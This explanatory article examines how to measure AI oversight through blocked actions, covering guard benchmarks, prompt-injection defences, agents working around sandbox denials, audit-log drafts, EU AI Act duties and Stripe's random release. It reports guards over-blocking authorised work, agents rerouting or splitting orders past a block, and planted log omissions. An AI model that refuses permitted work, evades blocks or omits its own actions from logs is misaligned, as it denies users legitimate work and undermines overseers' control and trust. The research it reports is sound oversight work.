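These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, and the article does not give the share of sessions flagged in each mode. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions. If the pipeline flagged 200 in each, about 13 manual sessions and 5 auto sessions would contain serious harm. If it flagged 100 manual sessions and 400 auto sessions, about 6 manual sessions and 10 auto sessions would contain serious harm, and auto mode would have the worse record. Anthropic says that auto mode lets Claude work for longer stretches, and longer sessions might attract more flags for minor matters, which alone would lower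 the share of flagged sessions with serious harm.

Users also chose their own mode. A team working on live databases might prefer to approve each command, and would also have more chances to damage a database. The comparison is consistent with auto mode being safer, but differences in flagging or in the work itself could produce the same gap. It also counts only harm that occurred, so it leaves out the effects of false blocks.

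### Counting blocks when the right answer is known

Unlike a production log, a benchmark can include labels showing which actions should have been allowed. *TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) simulates a shop in which an AI assistant serves customers played by another model. The assistant has a written policy and 33 tools for tasks such as issuing refunds and changing account details. The customer tries to talk the assistant into breaking the policy in some episodes, and wants something the policy allows in others, which are called benign. The researchers labelled which tool calls each task authorised, so they could check whether each block was correct.

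The study tested two automated reviewers. Tool-Guard applies fixed checks to the details of a proposed tool call and the shop's database. Policy-Guard is a language model that reads the policy, the conversation and a checklist for each tool. When either blocks a call, the assistant receives an explanation and can continue.

Across six assistants and 1,242 benign episodes for each reviewer, the blocks broke down as follows:

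| Blocked calls in benign episodes | Tool-Guard | Policy-Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised: a tool that the task forbids | 31 | 21 |
| Unauthorised: another tool, or the wrong details | 1 | 31 |
| Authorised, but passed later in the episode | 0 | 175 |
| Authorised and never approved | 0 | 147 |
| Total | 32 | 374 |

Block counts alone exaggerate Policy-Guard's usefulness relative to Tool-Guard's. Policy-Guard blocked nearly twelve times as many calls, but 322 of its 374 blocks, or 86 per cent, hit authorised calls. Every one of Tool-Guard's blocks stopped an unauthorised call.

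Blocks in benign episodes can also be correct, because the assistant sometimes tried to meet a legitimate request in a way that the policy forbade. A manager who classified blocks by whether the customer was honest would have counted all 32 of Tool-Guard's correct blocks as errors.

The 175 calls that passed later are harder to classify. Policy-Guard held them until the assistant completed a step on the checklist, such as getting the customer's explicit confirmation. Holding them delayed the task somewhat, but in some shops the extra confirmation might be worth having. Blocking the 147 calls that never passed did more damage. The assistant failed the customer's task in 100 of the 101 episodes that contained these calls.

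Policy-Guard's extra blocking added only a little protection. When customers tried to manipulate the assistant, it took a forbidden or unauthorised action in 17.3 per cent of episodes with no reviewer, 8.4 per cent with Tool-Guard and 6.6 per cent with Policy-Guard. The average success rate on legitimate tasks was 92.7 per cent with no reviewer and 95.6 per cent with Tool-Guard, but only 85.9 per cent with Policy-Guard.

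The number of blocked actions also depends on which assistant is under review. In benign episodes, Tool-Guard blocked 5.9 per cent of the calls by Mistral Large 3 that would have changed something, but none of those by Claude Opus 4.8. The checks were identical, so the difference came from what each assistant proposed. If a company switched assistants, its override rate could fall to zero without any change in the quality of review.

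A reviewer can block a large share of actions without being clearly more likely to block the bad ones. In *Influence Is Not Authority*, Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) tested AttriGuard, a defence against malicious instructions hidden in the material an agent reads. They paired actions the user had authorised with similar unauthorised ones, such as a transfer to the wrong person. AttriGuard blocked 113 of 240 authorised actions and 87 of 240 unauthorised ones. The difference was uncertain enough that the true block rate could be higher for either kind. In a production log that did not label actions as authorised or unauthorised, those 200 blocks would make the defence look effective.

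More detailed records don't solve this if they lack an independent judgement of each block. In *POLAR*, Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) describe a system that blocks an action unless it can find a good enough way to undo it. They tested it with six models on simulated airline, retail and telecom tasks and analysed all 1,745 blocks. In 910 cases, the system found no complete way to reverse the action. In 833, the action would have had an effect outside the system, such as sending an email.

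Like the filter codes in Kamat's trading system, these categories don't show whether the objection was right. Many of the retail blocks stopped returns and exchanges of delivered goods, which customers can legitimately request. Kang and colleagues therefore state that they cannot tell from their log how many blocks were mistaken or how much harm the blocks prevented.

Models scored higher on their tasks with POLAR in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and domain. In a separate test on airline tasks, a version that blocked nearly every change gained about as much as the full system, so even a higher score is not evidence that POLAR chose its blocks well.

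### What happens after a block

An AI agent usually keeps working after a block, whereas a customer may give up when a clerk blocks an order. *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that agents are designed to look for another path when a user denies permission, which makes it unclear what "deny" means. In auto mode, Claude usually tries a safer approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval.

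Repeated attempts inflate the count of blocked actions. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) ran 12 coding agents on 89 tasks under security restrictions like those a company might impose. The strictest setting limited network access, made most of the file system read-only and removed administrator privileges. The operating system enforced these limits, and the agents discovered them only when an action failed.

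Under that setting, the researchers had complete records for 2,051 trials. These contained 5,800 blocked actions, all of them in 675 trials. Network denials made up 90.5 per cent of the blocked actions, and the researchers estimate that 62 per cent of those denials were repeat attempts to reach a destination already blocked in the same trial. One trial included 86 repeat attempts on a single destination. Without the repeats, the total would be about 2,500.

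The agent didn't choose all of these repeats, because software that installs packages often retries a failed connection automatically. Five tasks accounted for more than half of the blocks. When a few tasks need files from websites outside the permitted list, a company with a similar log might wrongly conclude that its agents constantly tested its defences.

The count can also be too low. Davidovich and colleagues note that an agent leaves no evidence when it anticipates a restriction and never attempts the forbidden action. If a wholesaler's assistant stops recommending large orders because clerks refuse them, the number of blocks will fall, but the wholesaler will still lose the orders.

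When an agent finds another way to do a task after a block, the effect of the block may appear elsewhere. The researchers ran one coding task 100 times with no restrictions and 100 times under the strictest ones. The agent succeeded about as often under the restrictions, but the median computing cost of a run was 2.9 times as high. It typically abandoned the blocked approach and either built the tools it needed from source code or found substitute data. A log of only blocks and completed tasks would miss the added cost and make the restrictions look harmless.

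An assistant may also hand more work to people when a guard is in place. In a harder version of TACT-Bench, customers completed one legitimate request before trying to manipulate the assistant. With Policy-Guard, GPT-5.6 Sol handed 29 conversations to human staff before the manipulation began, compared with 2 without it. Hashemi Rad and colleagues excluded these conversations from the failure rate, so part of Policy-Guard's apparent improvement came from these early handoffs.

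The result of an episode therefore combines the effect of the block with the effect of whatever the agent did next. Ahad and colleagues followed AttriGuard's decisions to the end of each run. In the runs where outside text conflicted with the user's instructions, AttriGuard blocked 13 proposals for the unauthorised action they were tracking. In 12 of those cases, the agent then did what the user wanted. AttriGuard also blocked 9 proposals that matched the user's instructions, and in all 9 cases the user never got the intended result.

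A count of blocked actions would give only the total, 22. A list of final results would show 12 successes and 10 failures, but not that AttriGuard had caused some of the failures by stopping a correct action. Analysts need to connect each blocked proposal with the later attempts and the final result.

A block can affect whether the next action gets checked. In the version of AttriGuard that Ahad and colleagues tested, some interventions caused the software to skip its ordinary check on the next group of actions. Of 168 sensitive actions in the affected runs, 18 went through unchecked. This was a fault in one version, but it would have reduced the number of later blocks for a reason unrelated to safety.

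The wholesaler could face a simple form of the same problem if a clerk blocks a £10,000 order and the assistant resubmits it as two orders of £5,000, which another clerk ships. The log would then contain one block and two shipments. If the customer doesn't pay, the block prevented no loss, but anyone who treats each entry separately will count £10,000 of risk avoided.

### Using counts to notice a change

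A sudden change in the override rate is a good reason to investigate. If staff usually block 10 per cent of 1,000 orders a month and the orders are independent, chance alone would keep most months between about 81 and 119 blocks. A month with 200 blocks needs an explanation. The assistant may have become worse, a new clerk may be stricter, or the same few orders may be coming back repeatedly. Retries are not independent, so the wholesaler should count each order once before applying such a range.

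A steady rate is less reassuring, because two changes can cancel out:

| Per 1,000 orders | January | June |
|---|---|---|
| Bad orders recommended | 100 | 200 |
| Bad orders blocked | 60 | 60 |
| Good orders blocked | 40 | 40 |
| Override rate | 10% | 10% |
| Catch rate | 60% | 30% |
| Bad orders shipped | 40 | 140 |

The assistant has got worse and the clerks now catch a smaller share of its mistakes, yet the override rate hasn't changed. The wholesaler will discover the problem when the June invoices fall due. An organisation whose agent leaks data or weakens a security setting may not get such a clear signal.

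Counting blocked actions by type is more useful than watching the total, because it shows where to look. Policy-Guard's excessive blocking was concentrated in a few tools, including those for crediting loyalty points and returning delivered goods. A shop could have found that pattern in an ordinary log of blocks, but it would have had to check individual cases to learn whether the customers were entitled to their points and refunds.

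## What should be recorded when a recommendation is blocked, and what does the law require?

To judge a single block, an examiner needs to know what the system proposed, what the reviewer knew and why the reviewer refused. Most of this is hard to reconstruct later, because customers' credit scores change, software gets updated and reviewers forget phone calls. Someone therefore has to record it when the decision is made.

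### Recording decisions instead of actions

B's proposal on signed decision records, dated 13 August 2026, changes when the software writes an entry. The program that allows or denies an action writes an entry, called a decision record, as soon as it decides, whether or not an action follows.

B requires systems to protect denials as well as they protect approvals. That includes a digital signature, which lets a reader check who wrote a record and whether anyone has altered it since. If the software signs the record when the clerk blocks the order, the signature is evidence of what the clerk decided. But if it waits until an auditor asks for the file a year later, someone could have rewritten the clerk's reason in the meantime, and the signature is evidence only of what the database contained by then.

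The software must also add an entry whenever a case enters a state that someone may later need to know about. Suppose an order waits in the clerk's queue for four days, until the shop gives up and buys elsewhere. A log of final decisions would omit this order, but an entry made when the order joined the queue would show that it arrived and never left. As B acknowledges, the entry would not show whether the clerk was working on the order.

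Some systems cancel a proposal if nobody reviews it in time. B recommends that the organisation fix the rule for this deadline in advance, for example as a multiple of the normal review time, so that nobody can choose a deadline afterwards to excuse the result. An order that expires unread is lost to the wholesaler just like one that a clerk refuses, but no clerk judged it to be bad. Counting expired and refused orders together would distort any measure of the clerks' judgement.

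Each record also has to show whether the program that makes the decision enforces it. In what B calls a "fail-closed" system, the action cannot happen without approval. In an "advisory" system, another part of the organisation can go ahead anyway. If the wholesaler's warehouse can ship goods without the clerk's approval, an entry reading "blocked" doesn't prove that the goods weren't shipped. An analyst should check for a shipment before treating the payment result as missing. Blocked orders that shipped anyway will have payment results, but these orders are unlikely to be typical of blocked orders.

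### No agreed standard yet

B's document is an Internet-Draft, a working paper that expires after six months. It is an individual submission, not a standard. B has also filed a patent disclosure covering material in the draft, with royalty-free licensing terms.

The draft was meant for a working group that the IETF has not set up. In *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, Kühlewind (2026) asked in May for a session to form a group that would define common formats for auditing AI agents. The IETF declined the request on 6 July, more than five weeks before the date on B's draft.

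Work on the idea continues without a group. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026), also an individual draft, was updated on 7 September. It puts refusals, prompts and approvals in "interaction records". Its "action records" cover events at the point where an action took effect. A blocked command would therefore have no action record, and its exact details would have to go in the interaction record, whose format the draft leaves to future work.

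*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a more detailed format. The software must record a denial before the action could have run, because an entry made afterwards is not evidence that anything stopped the action. When a person overrides an agent, an optional field holds the person's identifier, the reason and the action the agent would have taken. Sharif also lists nine reason codes for denials, such as a missing permission or an out-of-date request. None covers a clerk's doubt that a customer will pay, but organisations may add their own codes.

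*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) examines a September 2026 draft on identity and permissions for AI agents, a proposal that an IETF working group has adopted. The draft's seven minimum audit fields include the action requested, but not the details that determine its effect, such as the recipient of an email. A log could meet that minimum and still not show whether a blocked email was going to a colleague or a journalist.

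Other standards bodies are further along. According to Zhao, ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI system logging, reached its final-draft stage in August 2026, and prEN 18229-1, a European one, was awaiting approval in late September.

### A record for one blocked order

Until a standard exists, an organisation can choose its fields by asking what someone will later want to know. The table does this for one of the wholesaler's blocked orders:

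| Field | Later question | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Exact proposal | What did the clerk stop? | Ship 40 patio heaters to customer 2217 for £8,400, payment due in 30 days |
| Inputs | Was the recommendation reasonable on the information available? | Two earlier invoices, paid 11 and 16 days late; credit score of 61, retrieved at 09:58 |
| System version | Would the current assistant still recommend this? | Assistant 4.2, credit policy 7 |
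| Alternatives | Was there a better choice than refusing the whole order? | Ship half; ask for payment in advance |
| What the reviewer saw | Could the clerk have noticed the problem? | Amount, score and a "recommended" label; late payments on a second tab, not opened |
| Decision | Who decided, and did the block take effect? | Blocked by clerk 3 at 10:11 on 12 November 2026; warehouse cannot ship without approval |
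| Reason | Did the clerk know something that the data omitted? | Doubt about payment: owner said by phone that the shop's lease ends in January |
| Time taken | Did the clerk have time to examine the order? | 9 minutes, including a 4-minute call |
| Release probability | What chance did this order have of going ahead despite the block? | 2%; not selected |
| What happened next | Did the block end the matter? | Assistant offered payment in advance at 10:12; shop declined on 13 November |
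| Snapshot | Can someone rerun the situation with a different decision? | Copy of the customer file, stock and prices at 10:02 |

The reason field records what the clerk learned on the phone call, and the lack of this information made estimates from ordinary logs unreliable. If clerks filled in the field after every call, including calls that ended in approval, an analyst could compare customers whose orders were blocked with customers who gave similar answers and whose orders shipped. That would make the complete-record assumption easier to defend. Shipped orders therefore need every field in the table except the one for random release.

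The log needs separate fields for the assistant's inputs and for what the reviewer saw, because the two can differ. The assistant had the late payments, but the clerk never opened the tab that displayed them. An examiner who assumed that the clerk had seen all the inputs would conclude that the late payments explained the block, when the reason was the lease.

The release probability matters only if the wholesaler ships a small random share of the orders that its clerks would block. The wholesaler has to record this probability at the time of each decision, because it may change from month to month. The snapshot is for replay, which means running the situation forward again with a different decision. It has to include information that is not in the order, such as stock levels.

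The clerk cannot fully record "what happened next" when making the decision. Later events should go into new entries with the same case number, leaving the original unchanged. If the assistant resubmits the order in two halves, the shared number will also keep an analyst from counting the halves as two unrelated proposals.

Recording who decided helps the customer as well as the manager. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, argue that people should be able to trace an agent's consequential actions to a person and contest them afterwards. They reviewed 89 sources and found few documented deployments that reliably allow both and keep the agent within what the person delegated. Similarly, a shop that wants to contest a refused order must find out whether the assistant or a clerk refused it, and on what grounds.

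### What a missing record does to an audit

A single missing field can make a question unanswerable, however long the log is. Nian and colleagues prove that when a rule that a program can check depends on a field that none of the relevant entries contains, the correct verdict is "undecidable". For example, if a log has no field for user approval, even ten million entries about tool calls will not show whether the rule "this tool requires prior user approval" was followed.

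The proof changes how an auditor should treat missing records. If the wholesaler's policy requires a phone call before a clerk refuses a new customer, and the log has no field for calls, the auditor can't report whether the clerks followed the policy.

Zhao extends the argument from single actions to claims about many actions, such as "a person approves every external email". A claim like this can be checked only if it specifies the policy, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it, who writes those records, and the rule for reaching a verdict. One clear exception can then contradict the claim. Confirming it is harder because the auditor also needs evidence that no action is missing from the records.

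Zhao uses two possible histories to prove that a company's own log can't provide that evidence. In the first, an agent sends two approved emails and logs both. In the second, it also sends a third email without approval and doesn't log it. The log is identical in both histories, so no reliable method that uses only the log can confirm that every email had approval.

Signatures can't reveal an entry that was never written. Neither can a hash chain, a common protection in which each entry contains a short code calculated from the previous one. Changing an entry later breaks the chain, so it protects only the entries that exist. Zhao cites an experiment from *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026), in which the researchers planted 28 omissions and fabrications in the log that an agent's software kept about itself. A hash chain over that log detected none, while a separate log kept outside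 the software detected all 28.

The separate record of blocked recommendations has to come from the point where the assistant submits its proposals. A mail gateway can provide this record for external emails that are sent, because they all pass through it, but a blocked email never gets that far. If the wholesaler's order system counts 1,000 recommendations, and the clerks' log contains 900 approvals and 97 blocks, three recommendations are unaccounted for.

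Zhao's proofs also assume that a company may omit actions but never invents them. This assumption is reasonable for actions that might break a rule, since few companies would invent their own violations. It is less safe for blocks, because a company may want to make its oversight look active by inventing some. Checking each block against an independent record of proposals would expose any block without a matching proposal.

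Recording decisions as they happen need not slow a system down much. Nian and colleagues report tests of Aegis, a program that intercepts an AI agent's tool calls and allows them, blocks them or holds them for a person to review. Aegis records these three outcomes as separate states, signs the log entries and chains them together. Over 1,000 calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds and 99 per cent of delays were no more than 23.1 milliseconds, while a language model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond. Aegis wrongly blocked 6 of 500 harmless calls.

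Reconstructing a record afterwards works less well. Nian and colleagues describe a method that hides a statistical signal in the text each AI agent writes, so that an auditor can later work out which agent wrote which part. In tests with groups of four to six agents, it correctly attributed 82 to 87 per cent of the text. When the researchers removed everything that identified the agents, the figure fell to 22 to 24 per cent, compared with at most about 4 per cent for other methods. These methods all need the text, so they can't be used if a reviewer blocks an email and the software discards the draft.

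These studies don't show how often real systems lose records of refusals. Nian and colleagues scanned six well-known open-source agent projects and found 617 security problems, but those were weaknesses in the code, not missing log entries. Zhao's worked example uses invented records.

### Privacy, storage and cautious reviewers

A full decision record contains more personal information than a record of a completed sale. The wholesaler would keep the credit history of a shop owner it turned away, a note about the owner's lease and a minute-by-minute account of a clerk's work. Logs of AI agents can be even more intrusive. Kühlewind and Birkholz warn that these logs can reveal a user's intentions, the data an agent handled and the user's activity across several services.

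Their main remedy is to store the content separately from the proof that it existed. The shared log holds only a hash, a short code calculated from the content, while the organisation keeps the content elsewhere under its own controls. Sharif's format also uses hashes in place of raw inputs, and it lets a company delete a record's content, leaving a marker that preserves the chain.

This protects privacy but limits later review. A hash can confirm that a document is the one the clerk saw, but nobody can recover the document's contents from it. If the wholesaler deletes the customer's file and keeps only its hash, nobody can re-examine the decision or replay it. The organisation still has to decide how long it needs the content itself.

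The wholesaler could sensibly keep a short entry for years, with the customer's name removed, recording the decision, the reason code, the version and the release probability. It would keep the customer's file, the clerk's notes and the snapshot in a restricted store and delete them sooner. Since customers have 30 days to pay, keeping these for a year would leave plenty of time to check whether refused shops defaulted with other suppliers. A mortgage lender would need longer, because its borrowers may take years to default.

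Text records are cheap to store, but snapshots can be expensive. Sharif recommends keeping each record to 64 kilobytes or less. At 64 kilobytes each, the wholesaler's 1,000 monthly decisions would take up 64 megabytes. An organisation whose agents made a million decisions a day would produce about 23 terabytes a year, which is affordable for a company of that size. But if replaying an agent's command required a 5-gigabyte copy of its working files, 10,000 snapshots would take up 50 terabytes. The organisation could reduce this by saving only what changed since the previous snapshot, or by taking snapshots for every block but only a random sample of approvals.

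A clerk who expects a manager to use the reason field in a dispute may write something safe rather than informative. For example, the clerk may enter "credit risk", which is hard to criticise but gives an analyst almost no information. The real reason may be that "the owner sounded evasive", but writing that invites an argument and possibly a complaint of prejudice. Such reasons are worth recording because some of them will turn out to be prejudice.

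The form can also change the decision. If blocking an order requires a written explanation and approving it takes one click, a busy clerk has a reason to approve. A clerk whose manager looks only at unpaid invoices has a reason to block. Asking for the same short explanation in a random sample of approvals would weaken the incentive to approve. Keeping the explanations out of individual performance reviews would help with both problems, but it would make it harder to deal with a careless clerk.

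### Does EU law require a log of blocks?

The EU's AI Act places most of its record-keeping duties on high-risk systems. A provider is the organisation that develops such a system and supplies it under its own name, and a deployer is one that uses it. The relevant duties are:

| Article | Who must comply | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can automatically record events throughout its life |
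| 14 | Provider | Design the system so that people can oversee it, and can disregard, override or reverse its output |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the automatically generated logs under its control, normally for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Monitor the system, keep the logs under its control, normally for at least six months, and report risks and serious incidents |
| 72 | Provider | Collect and analyse data on the system's performance after it goes on sale |
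| 73 | Provider | Report serious incidents to the authorities, in most cases within 15 days |

The EU has postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. The amendment that delayed them entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) gives the late arrival of technical standards as one reason for the delay. Sharif's draft, dated three weeks after the amendment took effect, still uses the old date of 2 August 2026.

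Articles 72 and 73 are in a different chapter from the other four, but they also concern only high-risk systems, so in practice they depend on the same dates.

Annex III covers credit assessment only for natural persons. The wholesaler's assistant would probably fall outside this entry if it assessed only limited companies, but it would probably count as high-risk if the wholesaler also intended it to assess sole traders. Many other agents whose actions people block, including coding assistants, are not high-risk in ordinary use, so these articles would not require any log of refusals.

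The EU AI Act doesn't expressly require high-risk systems to log each blocked recommendation. Article 12 refers to "events" without defining them. Its stated purposes for the logs include identifying situations that may create a risk, supporting the provider's monitoring under Article 72, and helping the deployer monitor the system in use. Frequent overrides by trained staff are relevant to all of these purposes, which is a good argument for recording them.

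However, Articles 19 and 26 only require organisations to keep the logs that the AI system generates automatically. If the wholesaler's clerk blocks an order inside the assistant's own screen, the assistant can log the block. If the clerk cancels the order in separate warehouse software, the assistant may never receive that information, so its log could show the recommendation to ship but not the block.

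The Act does list minimum log contents for remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in camera footage, but the list doesn't clearly cover refusals either. Under Article 12, the log must identify the people who verified the results, but the list doesn't include what they concluded. Article 14 guarantees that the overseer of a high-risk system can override its output, but doesn't require a record of the override.

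Article 72 provides the strongest case for recording blocked recommendations. A provider must use the data it collects to evaluate whether the system continues to meet the Act's requirements, which include effective human oversight. It probably cannot evaluate that oversight without knowing when people intervened and what they stopped. But the article lets the provider choose which data to collect in its monitoring plan, and deployers hold much of the information.

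On the safest reading, a provider should make a high-risk system capable of recording blocks, and a deployer should keep those records once they exist. It is uncertain whether an authority could penalise a company for failing to log a particular refusal. Complying would not necessarily produce a useful record, since an entry with only a time and the word "rejected" might satisfy the duty. Zhao similarly criticises Article 12 more generally for requiring recording without specifying which records would settle a claim.

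### Reporting a harm that did not happen

Suppose an AI system that manages pressure in a city's gas network recommends a setting that would burst a main, and an engineer blocks it. The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly leads to" death, serious damage or another listed harm. Because the engineer prevented the harm, the provider doesn't have to report a serious incident under Article 73.

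Article 26 may still require a report, even if no harm has occurred. If a deployer has reason to believe that using the system as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use. One dangerous recommendation might not be enough to trigger this duty, but a dozen in a month probably would be. The deployer will notice a dozen only if someone has recorded them, so an unclear logging duty weakens the reporting duty.

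The EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices defines serious incidents more broadly than the AI Act, including those that "might have led" to a patient's death. If a nurse stops a dangerous dose that a faulty device recommended, the manufacturer may have to report it even though the patient was unharmed. The AI Act doesn't use that phrase, so it is hard to interpret Article 73 as requiring reports of prevented harm.

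California took a more direct approach to self-driving cars. For about a decade from 2014, it required companies testing them to file annual public reports of disengagements, which are treated here as blocks. A disengagement occurred when the self-driving system failed or when safety required the test driver to take over. The companies also reported the distance driven and the cause of each disengagement.

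To decide whether "safety required" a takeover, a company had to judge what the car would have done without it, which nobody had observed. Each company made that judgement for itself, so two companies with equally cautious drivers could report very different numbers. A company could also improve its figures by testing on quiet roads. Journalists and investors still used the annual totals to rank companies, which gave the companies a reason to classify doubtful takeovers as unnecessary and leave them out.

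In April 2025, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles proposed new reporting on system failures, hard braking and vehicles that become stuck on the road. These events are easier to define, since a recorder can measure hard braking without anyone judging what would have happened if the driver hadn't intervened. But they are less useful for answering the original question of whether the driver needed to intervene, because a record of hard braking shows only that the car stopped suddenly.

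Aviation authorities collect reports of near misses and try to reduce the incentive to hide them. In the United States, NASA has run a confidential reporting system for pilots, controllers and other staff since 1976. NASA removes identifying details, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for people who promptly report an unintentional violation. EU law makes some reports compulsory and protects the people who make them. Its definition of a reportable occurrence includes an event that "if not corrected or addressed, could endanger" an aircraft. That comes close to describing a harmful recommendation that a person blocked.

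A similar system for AI would encourage a clerk to write "the owner sounded evasive", or an engineer to admit that they almost approved a dangerous setting. But voluntary reports can't be used to calculate a catch rate, because people report only what they notice and think is worth reporting. A rise in reports may therefore mean more danger or more willingness to report it.

Near misses in aviation also leave better evidence than blocked recommendations do. When two aircraft pass too close, radar shows how far apart they were, but a blocked pressure setting leaves no such measurement.

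All of these reporting schemes are designed to detect danger, so they don't cover false blocks, in which a reviewer stops a safe and useful action. If the wholesaler wants to know how many good customers it turned away, it will have to collect the evidence without a regulator asking for it.

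## Can some blocked recommendations be carried out at random?

The wholesaler could find out how blocked orders would have turned out by shipping a few of them. If staff chose which ones, they would pick those that looked safest, and the results wouldn't represent the rest. In random release, a computer picks a small share of the blocked recommendations at random, the organisation carries them out despite the block, and an analyst uses the results to estimate how all the blocked ones would have turned out. The Dane County trial instead randomised whether judges saw the advice, and left every decision to them.

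### Shipping 20 of the 100 blocked orders

For the wholesaler, the procedure has four steps:

1. The clerk blocks an order without knowing whether the block will stand.
2. A computer makes a random draw that gives the order a known chance of shipping anyway, here 20 per cent. It records this release probability and the result of the draw.
3. The warehouse ships the selected orders on the usual terms. A month later, the accounts show which customers paid.
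4. An analyst weights each released order by one divided by its release probability. At 20 per cent, each released order counts as five.

Suppose the computer releases 20 of the 100 blocked orders and 12 go unpaid. At that rate, about 60 of the 100 blocked orders were bad. Adding the 45 unpaid orders that staff allowed gives 105 bad orders in 1,000, so the unassisted failure rate is about 10.5 per cent. The catch rate is 60/105, or about 57 per cent, and about 40 of the blocks were false.

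With a sample of only 20, the margin of error is roughly 20 percentage points either way. If between 40 and 80 of the blocked orders were bad, the catch rate is between 47 and 64 per cent. Without any releases, the possible range would have been 0 to 69 per cent.

Even the low end of this range, 40 bad orders, is well above the 17 needed for the blocks to save money. With the same £1,000 loss on each unpaid order and £200 profit on each paid one, the test cost £10,400.

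The 57 per cent measures the clerks' judgement, not the protection the wholesaler received, because twelve of the bad orders the clerks blocked shipped anyway.

### Why the weighting works

The estimate of all bad orders is:

- estimated bad orders = sum of *y* / *p* over all orders that shipped

Here *y* is 1 for an unpaid order and 0 for a paid one, and *p* is the order's chance of shipping once the clerk had decided. That chance is 1 for orders the clerk allowed and 0.2 for orders the clerk blocked, so the estimate is 45/1 + 12/0.2 = 105.

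The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over every draw the computer could have made equals the true total. If a blocked customer would not have paid, the order ships one time in five and adds 5 to the estimate. The other four times, it stays blocked and adds nothing. The average is 0.2 × 5 = 1, the right count for one bad order. A good order adds nothing either way. The average is correct for any release probability *p* above zero, because *p* × (*y* / *p*) = *y*.

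The catch rate is calculated by dividing one estimate by another, so it can be slightly too high or too low on average in small samples. This error shrinks as more blocked recommendations are released.

With random release, evaluators also don't need to assume that the record is complete. The clerk may have blocked an order because of a phone call that nobody recorded, but the call doesn't affect which orders the computer draws. On average, worrying calls are therefore as common among the released orders as among the blocked orders.

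The method still works only if the recorded probability is the real one. If warehouse staff hold back released orders that alarm them, the true chance of shipping is below 20 per cent for the worst orders, and the estimate will be too low. Released orders must also be handled like any other order. If a clerk chases those customers for payment, they may pay more often than they otherwise would.

### How Stripe came to release payments

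Stripe, which processes online payments for businesses, uses software that scores each payment for fraud risk and blocks those with high scores, so the reviewer here is an automated check. Michael Manapat, then at Stripe, explained in his talk *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models* (2018) why the company began letting some of the high-scoring payments through.

In his account, a team trains a fraud model on payments from January to September and tests it on those from October. It leaves a gap of about 60 days before launch because cardholders take time to dispute a charge. The test results look good, and the company starts blocking payments that score above 50. A year later, the team repeats the procedure with the same features and type of model, and the test results are much worse.

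Manapat attributed the large drop to the first model, which had spent the year blocking fraud. The blocked payments had no outcome, so they disappeared from the data. Fraudsters do adapt, but he rejected that as the explanation for such a large drop. In the abstract for an earlier talk of the same title, he notes that the next model then has far fewer examples of fraud to learn from, mostly of the kinds the first model missed. The dates in his account are illustrative, and he gives no figures for the drop.

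Executed orders make the wholesaler's assistant look better than it is. Stripe's new model looked worse because the first model had removed easily recognised fraud from both the test and the training data.

The simplest remedy that Manapat describes is to let through 5 per cent of the payments that the model would block. He illustrates it with what he calls "fake numbers":

| Invented example | Score of 50 or below | Score above 50 |
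|---|---|---|
| Payments | 900,000 | 100,000 |
| Payments carried out | 900,000 | 5,000 |
| Fraudulent payments among those carried out | 10,000 | 4,000 |
| Estimated fraudulent payments in total | 10,000 | 80,000 |

Precision, the share of blocks that were right, is 4,000/5,000 = 0.80. Recall, or the catch rate, is 80,000/90,000 = 0.89. When the team trains its next model, it gives each released payment a weight of 20, so that the training data resemble the payments Stripe would see if it blocked nothing.

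Real fraud is much rarer than in this example. Stripe's *How we built it* puts it at around 1 in 1,000 payments and reports that the system wrongly blocks 0.1 per cent of legitimate payments. A million payments would include about 1,000 fraudulent ones, and the system would wrongly block about 1,000 legitimate ones. Even if it caught all the fraud, about half of its blocks would be mistakes. This assumes that the fraud figure includes attempts that Stripe blocked, which the article doesn't make clear. The article also doesn't explain how Stripe estimated the 0.1 per cent, which can't be calculated from completed payments alone.

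Releasing the same 5 per cent of payments at every score lets through near-certain fraud as often as doubtful cases. Manapat therefore recommends releasing a smaller share as the score rises: many payments that score 51, fewer that score 60, and perhaps one in 1,000 or 10,000 of those that score 100. He imagines a risk team that deliberately lets through $10,000 of fraud a month, and argues that most of it should come from payments near the cut-off, where the model is least certain.

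The slope makes the estimates noisier. A payment released with a chance of 1 in 10,000 counts as 10,000 payments, so Stripe's first precision and recall figures, tracked over a rolling 90-day period, jumped whenever one of these payments entered or left the period. A steep curve also makes some mistakes slow to correct. If the model gives a score of 100 to a harmless kind of payment, the company will release very few of them and may take years to notice.

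Manapat suggests measuring the uncertainty by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing a new sample from the recorded cases, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the estimate each time. The spread of these estimates shows how far off the original might be. But if no payment with a very high weight was released during the period, bootstrapping cannot show how much one would have changed the estimate.

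### Testing rules that nobody has used

Released cases can also show how a different rule would have performed. This is off-policy evaluation, in which an analyst uses data collected under one decision rule, or policy, to judge another. Manapat gives a small invented example with four payments whose results are known:

| Score | Chance of being carried out | Weight | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1 | Legitimate |
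| 45 | 1 | 1 | Fraudulent |
| Between 50 and 62 | 0.25 | 4 | Legitimate |
| 65 | 0.2 | 5 | Fraudulent |

An analyst can now calculate precision and recall for any cut-off by adding up weights instead of counting payments:

| Block payments that score above | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6/10 = 0.60 | 6/6 = 1.00 |
| 50 (current rule) | 5/9 = 0.56 | 5/6 = 0.83 |
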